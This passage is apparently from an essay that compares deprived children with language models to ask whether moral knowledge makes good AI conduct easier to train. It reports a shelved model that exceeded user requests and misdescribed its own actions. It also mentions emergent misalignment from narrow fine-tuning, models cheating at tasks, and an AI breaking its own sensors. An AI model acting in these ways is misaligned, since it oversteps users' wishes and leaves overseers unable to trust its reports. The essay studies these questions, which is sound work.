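The gap between what models say and what they do also matters outside experiments designed to produce it. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal testing raised safety concerns, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests showed the model could overstep what a user had asked for and describe its own actions inaccurately. Both faults are more serious because the model was meant to carry out complex tasks with less human help.

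A model this capable could presumably explain why it is wrong to misreport one's work. If so, its conduct fell short of its knowledge. But a model may also exceed its instructions because it misjudges what the user would allow, and give a false account because it has lost track of a long task. To distinguish between these explanations, the testers would have to establish what the model could work out about the user's wishes at the time. Still, the case shows that a company with a strong incentive to train good conduct can fail to do so in one of its most advanced models.

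### Whether moral knowledge makes good conduct easier to train

These results can also be read more optimistically. If a pretrained model can already tell honesty from deceit, post-training only has to make it act honestly, and the model may then extend this to situations that the training never covered. On this reading, moral knowledge makes good conduct much easier to train, without guaranteeing it.

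Several findings fit this view. The moral categories were present before post-training, and an existing pattern of activity was enough to make the fine-tuned Llama model more honest. Tice's models needed only a small set of documents about well-behaved AI, added late in training. Emergent misalignment may even be a reason for optimism. If training on one narrow kind of bad conduct can spread to other behavior because the model already has a concept of a bad character, good conduct might spread in the same way.

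The cashier's case shows why this may be harder than it sounds. When people reward good answers, a model that cares about the truth and one that says whatever its raters like can both earn the rewards. Better moral knowledge helps both, since a model that knows what people approve of can please them more reliably. Siding with the narrator of an advice post is a mild form of pleasing people in this way. Similarly, understanding false beliefs makes a model better at both correcting and causing misunderstandings.

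The Llama model's share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, which suggests good conduct that is easy to train may also be easy to lose. People with psychopathic traits mostly seem to know what others consider wrong, so this knowledge does not reliably produce good conduct in humans either.

Researchers could test the optimistic view by pretraining models on text with different amounts of moral discussion and then giving them all identical post-training. If the view is right, models trained on more moral discussion should need fewer examples to behave well, and should keep behaving well when nothing suggests they are being tested. In Minder's experiment, which came fairly close to this design, early comments on right and wrong helped much less when post-training did not use the same voice. This suggests that moral knowledge helps most when post-training deliberately builds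 on it.

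## Which conclusions carry over from children to language models

Studies of deprived children are only weak evidence that a language model needs somebody to respond to it. Models are trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears, and stress, hunger or abuse may have caused part of the children's difficulties. The children's successes are no stronger evidence about models than their failures, because children are born with social drives that models lack. Both children and models show a gap between knowing what is right and doing it, but the evidence for the gap in models comes from experiments on models.

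### What each group lacked

| Case | Missing | Still available | What suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor, Anna and Genie | Language and company, often food and care too | Very little | Language, and in Anna's case intelligence |
| Isabelle and the Czech twins | Ordinary speech, schooling and company | One companion who responded | Speech and intelligence, until good care began |
| Late learners of sign language | A language they could perceive | Usually family, food and schooling | Grammar, sometimes false-belief tasks |
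| Homesigners | A shared language, most schooling | Relatives who answered their gestures | Possibly false-belief tasks |
| Children in Romanian institutions | Steady carers, stimulation, often food | Shift workers and other children | IQ, attachment, attention, friendships |
| Children in London nurseries | Lasting relationships with carers | Toys, books and plenty of talk | Friendships, but not language or IQ |
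| Children in St Petersburg orphanages | Steady, responsive carers | Food, medical care, toys | Social skills, communication and cognition |
| Terezín children | Parents and a steady adult | One another | Trust in adults, at first |
| Young men in Cali | Family life, from about age ten | Earlier years in a family, staff, peers | Willingness to excuse accidents |
| Jim | A full language shared with his mother | Her care, television, briefly a nursery school | Sentence structure, until he had help |
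| Babies taught by recordings | A teacher who responded | Natural speech, and a family at home | Learning of foreign speech sounds |
| A model in pretraining | Any response from people, a body, carers | Far more language than a child hears | Unknown, for lack of a comparable model that had these things |

Researchers can call a child's low score a deficit because they know how other children score. A pretrained model also has weaknesses, such as making mistakes about what people believe when a question is reworded. But there is no otherwise identical model that learned through conversation, so researchers can't tell which of these weaknesses come from a lack of interaction.

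Genie is a poor comparison for a model trained almost entirely on text, because she had almost no language. Homesigners also lack language, but they have company, which the model does not. If homesigners fail false-belief tasks because they miss other people's talk about beliefs and motives, their failure is a reason to expect text to help, since text is full of such talk.

The closest counterpart to a language model is a baby who hears Mandarin only from recordings, though that baby watched only a few hours of them and went home to parents who responded. The babies learned no Mandarin sounds from the recordings, but older children do learn words from television, so age also matters. A model starts out knowing no language, like the baby. After enough text, it is more like the older child, who can use what is already familiar to make sense of the rest.

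### The argument in three steps

To apply a conclusion about children to language models, one has to show that missing some experience caused a deficit, that every child needs the experience, and that a language model, which is a different kind of learner, needs it too. For contingent interaction, the case gets weaker at each step.

There is reasonable evidence that a lack of responsive adults caused some of the harm. Babies learned from live Mandarin speakers but not from films of them, and social skills rose fastest in the Russian orphanage where carers became more responsive and each child had fewer of them. Neither study isolates the effect of responsiveness. The Bucharest study doesn't either, because moving to a foster family changed nearly everything in a child's life at once.

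Whether children need interaction depends on what they are learning. Toddlers can learn words from conversations between other people, so they do not need interaction for each new word. There is no clean test of whether children need it to learn a first language or to develop concern for others, because every baby has to be fed, and feeding involves some interaction. The Terezín children looked after one another without a steady adult caregiver, but they had spent years responding to each other.

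Experiments on pretrained models have already answered part of the third question. Without anyone responding to them, these models learn to distinguish moral categories, and some become moderately sensitive to what a character in a story knows. A learner with that much text can therefore acquire some moral knowledge by observation alone. Whether it can also learn good conduct this way remains open, because pretraining teaches a model to continue both a swindler's letter and an honest doctor's.

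Arguing from the children's successes is just as risky. The Terezín children learned to share without much adult teaching, and many Romanian adoptees became attached to their new parents after years of neglect. But these children presumably wanted company and comfort to begin with, so their recovery is not evidence that a model can make up in post-training for what it missed in pretraining.

### Six differences between a child and a model

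**Inborn drives.** Babies are predisposed to attend to faces, emotional expressions and intentional movements, according to *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets*, a review of Heyes's book. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces compassion, friendship and the sense of fairness to innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, separate from the parts of the brain that learn. The evidence Byrnes gives in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* comes from rodents, so extending it to human compassion is conjecture.

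Language models lack the drives that children bring to learning, which is a reason to expect a model to do worse than a child given the same evidence. This lack also weakens the case for giving models more interaction. If a mother's smile teaches her baby because the baby already wants it, similar feedback may teach a model nothing.

**Stress, hunger and abuse** harmed many of the children and have no obvious counterpart in pretraining, so a model may avoid some of the children's difficulties even though nobody responds to it. This difference is a major reason for caution in applying the findings on Genie and the Romanian adoptees to models, but a minor one for the studies of babies who watched recordings and the comparison between Russian orphanages, in which food and medical care stayed the same.

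A child's brain matures with age whether or not the child gets the right experience, while a model's weights change only in training. Models that started a second language late learned it well, which gives some reason to think values can be taught late too. But the same models forgot most of their first language, so later training may also erase good values that a model learned early. Developers can also make a model change less as training goes on by lowering the learning rate.

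GPT-3 was trained on 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard. Even if a word of conversation taught a child as much as 1,000 words of text teach a model, GPT-3 would still have had twice the child's experience. The model therefore has an advantage wherever more examples help. More examples don't help when every one fits the same two explanations. For example, a cashier who is always honest in front of a camera might value honesty or might only fear being caught.

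Text records what people thought and wanted as well as what they did, so a learner can get more from it than from silently watching people. It also records cruelty and fraud. In *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee*, Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) point out that adults keep even some accurate material from children, because a child may copy what it shows. They argue that developers should "educate" algorithms with similar care.

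But leaving out bad examples is not enough. In one of the experiments on timing, the model trained only on filtered text was the least safe before post-training. Readers also don't face the consequences of the acts they read about. A boy who snatches a toy may lose it again or see his friend walk away, while a model that correctly predicts the snatching in a text only gets a lower loss.

Studies of deprived children tell us less about the assistants people use than about pretrained models, because the assistants have also received feedback in post-training. It is still unclear how much the feedback adds. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a model asked for a difficult proof has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of answering correctly before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining and 30 per cent after all of post-training. On these figures, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and post-training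 by only 300.

Byrnes uses the example to argue that models owe their abilities mostly to imitating people, and warns that this may change as developers rely more on rewards. For conduct, though, even a small multiple can matter a great deal. Roughly doubling the chance that a model reports its work honestly, from 50 to 99 per cent, turns an unreliable assistant into a fairly reliable one.

### Taking part, or reading about it

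Aydin and colleagues come closest to applying the findings from orphanages to language models. They argue that empathy, trust and reciprocity are "forged not by watching interactions, but by being part of them". They therefore propose rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single first-person narrator, who studies with a trusted teacher, talks with friends and belongs to a family. In their example, a grandfather explains that people will be kind to those who are kind to them, and the narrator agrees.

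But these dialogues are scripts, and the model only learns to predict them. Like the children who could only observe, it is still learning by observation alone, though from a different point of view. If Aydin and colleagues are right that people have to take part to acquire empathy, their remedy does not provide that participation.

The remedy could also work because a model that reads everything in the voice of one decent narrator may come to behave like that narrator by default, instead of being able to imitate any author equally well. Aydin and colleagues give this as one of their reasons. The later experiment is consistent with this explanation, since first-person comments throughout pretraining improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas. That experiment included no social interaction, so it supports early commentary but doesn't test the claim about taking part.

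To test that claim, researchers could train one model on scripted conversations and another on the same number of conversations with a partner whose replies depended on what the model had just said. They could train a third model on transcripts of the second model's conversations. If the second model behaved better than the third, the difference could not come from the text.

### Whether alignment requires language

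The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024) that an AI system's values cannot robustly match people's unless the system and people can communicate in language. Parents already produce intelligent beings whose values may differ from their own and whom they cannot fully control. LaCroix thinks parents manage to pass on norms and goals partly because they can talk to their children.

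LaCroix's main argument comes from economics. When an owner hires a manager, the two may want different things. If the owner could see everything the manager knew and did, a suitable contract could make the manager act as the owner wished. LaCroix concludes that the underlying problem is missing information, and that only language can convey information in as much detail as a complicated task requires, because behaviour is too ambiguous and asking people what they want is much faster than watching them.

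Homesigners fit this account fairly well. Their ordinary family relationships suggest that gestures are enough for everyday cooperation, but homesigners may fail to understand what others believe. LaCroix also accepts that simple signals can align simple values.

The contract argument is less convincing for a very capable AI system. A contract controls a manager who wants the pay and fears losing the job, but an AI system that nobody could reward or punish might understand its instructions perfectly and ignore them. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic result comes from an idealised model, and says that language is not sufficient for alignment.

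LaCroix also argues that language models produce only form, so their output has no meaning and their progress is no cause for optimism. But LaCroix's condition requires only a working command of language, which current models seem to have, since they usually do what people tell them in ordinary sentences. If so, they already meet the condition, and the model that OpenAI shelved for exceeding its instructions illustrates why meeting it is not enough.

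### The argument from inborn drives

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scott Viteri argues that training shapes a capable AI more than its hardware or architecture does. Networks that do a job well tend to form the same concepts, such as detectors for curves in pictures. Viteri expects values to converge too, because they consist of concepts. He thinks octopuses that built language models would have roughly human values, because they would first have had to learn to cooperate on an enormous scale.

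However, members of a group can cooperate with each other without cooperating with outsiders. The Terezín children shared scrupulously with one another but bit the adults. Viteri concedes that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well internally, and leaves the connection with human values to a later post. Viteri also expects AI to become clever before it becomes wise, so even if values converge, they may do so too late.

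Byrnes objected in the discussion that a human upbringing has its usual effect only on a learner with a child's motivations. A rock raised by a loving family would learn nothing, and a program might play chess against itself for ten years and learn almost nothing from the family. Children play together because they want to, and programmers would have to build that motivation into a program.

Training a model to predict a family's speech would not supply it either. The model would say "I'm hungry" when somebody else was about to say it. It would learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, because the signal would not help it predict other people. Viteri replied that programmers could shape the model lightly, by letting it act and training it to predict what it then observed, and expected it to act in ways that made its surroundings more predictable. Byrnes pointed out that the model could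 do that most easily by breaking its own sensors.

Byrnes gives a fuller version in *Two paths forward* (revised in January 2026), which concerns a future kind of AI that would learn as a brain does. Such an AI would need both suitable social drives and suitable experience to develop good values. Wolves and chimpanzees, for example, sometimes maul people who have raised them from birth with great affection. Byrnes also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a child's response to loving parents is a product of evolution, so an AI without that response would not acquire it from being loved.

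Upbringing still matters. Byrnes mentions feral children and a Romanian orphanage as extreme examples of its importance. The raised callous-unemotional traits in the Bucharest trial also suggest that ordinary human drives do not guarantee concern for others, though they may be necessary for it.

Byrnes thinks that people learn socially more by watching than by interacting, and cites anthropological work which found that direct teaching is rare in most cultures. A brain-like AI with the right drives might therefore learn mostly from videos. This would take much less time than learning through conversation, because a machine that learned a thousand times faster than a person could go through about twenty years of experience in a week, but people cannot talk at that speed.

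The studies of children support this view for older children, who learn words from recordings and from overhearing, but much less for babies. Children who are rarely taught can also still interact often with other people, by playing, begging and quarreling.

Byrnes thinks language models learn differently from people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he gives the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer without social drives would learn that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it, but would want to queue only if they already liked ice cream. Ordinary people also feel some pull to fit in. A language model needs neither motive, because pretraining directly trains it to produce text like the text it sees. After enough text about people who queue, it will write about queuing.

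If this is right, a language model can learn decent behaviour by observation in a way that a child cannot, and its lack of drives matters less than the comparison with children suggests. The same mechanism copies bad behaviour just as directly. Byrnes also expects the advantage to shrink as developers select models more for success at tasks, because a model can often succeed by cheating.

### Values that a program can check

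A different response is to stop relying on the learner to absorb values correctly. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, still teach values from the start but add explicit rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority, and some rules are strict. To choose between two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which their number of violations differs and picks the action with fewer violations there.

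When an attacker asks where somebody is hiding, a truthful answer breaks the rule against endangering life (priority 100), while a lie breaks the rule of truthfulness (priority 50). The program chooses the lie but still records it as a violation. If two actions break the same rules, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a teacher can turn the case into a new lesson.

Drechsler and Plump say that AI need not imitate children literally, so evidence from orphanages has little bearing on their proposal. Its difficulties come from writing values by hand. In their example settings, non-discrimination is a strict rule but the protection of life is not. The program would therefore reject a discriminatory action that saved a life and choose one that let the person die but broke no strict rule. They present the settings only as an illustration and say that a fixed order may be too rigid.

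Someone or something must also recognise when the rules apply. The program can rank manipulation below honest advice, but it cannot identify which advice is manipulative. That takes social understanding, which a model would still have to learn from people or text. Drechsler and Plump have built the ranking program and outlined how it could guide training, but they have not yet trained a language model with it.

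### How far the children should change anyone's mind

Suppose researchers find a deficit in children who lacked contingent interaction, and this finding had a probability of 0.6 if every kind of learner needs interaction and 0.5 if only humans do. Both probabilities are well below 1 because a small study can miss a real effect. The finding multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Someone who began with even odds would end up about 55 per cent confident that every kind of learner needs interaction.

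The factor is small because both hypotheses predict that deprived children will do badly. Multiplying it again for every new study would be a mistake, because once it is clear that children need interaction, another study confirming this cannot help decide whether language models need it too.

The finding is more informative to someone who doubts that even children need interaction. The starting probabilities here are invented too.

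| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of the deficit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every learner needs interaction | 20% | 0.6 | 30% |
| Only humans need it | 40% | 0.5 | 50% |
| No learner needs it | 40% | 0.2 | 20% |

The chance that a model needs interaction rises from 20 to 30 per cent, mostly because the finding counts against the third hypothesis. If the same person had ruled out that hypothesis at the start, the chance would have risen only from 33 to 37.5 per cent.

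An experiment on a model could change these numbers much more. Suppose that a model trained without contingent interaction has a 10 per cent chance of behaving well in a demanding test if every learner needs interaction, and a 50 per cent chance otherwise. Good behaviour would then lower the probability that every learner needs interaction from 30 per cent to about 8, while bad behaviour would raise it only to about 44, because a model can also behave badly for reasons unrelated to interaction.
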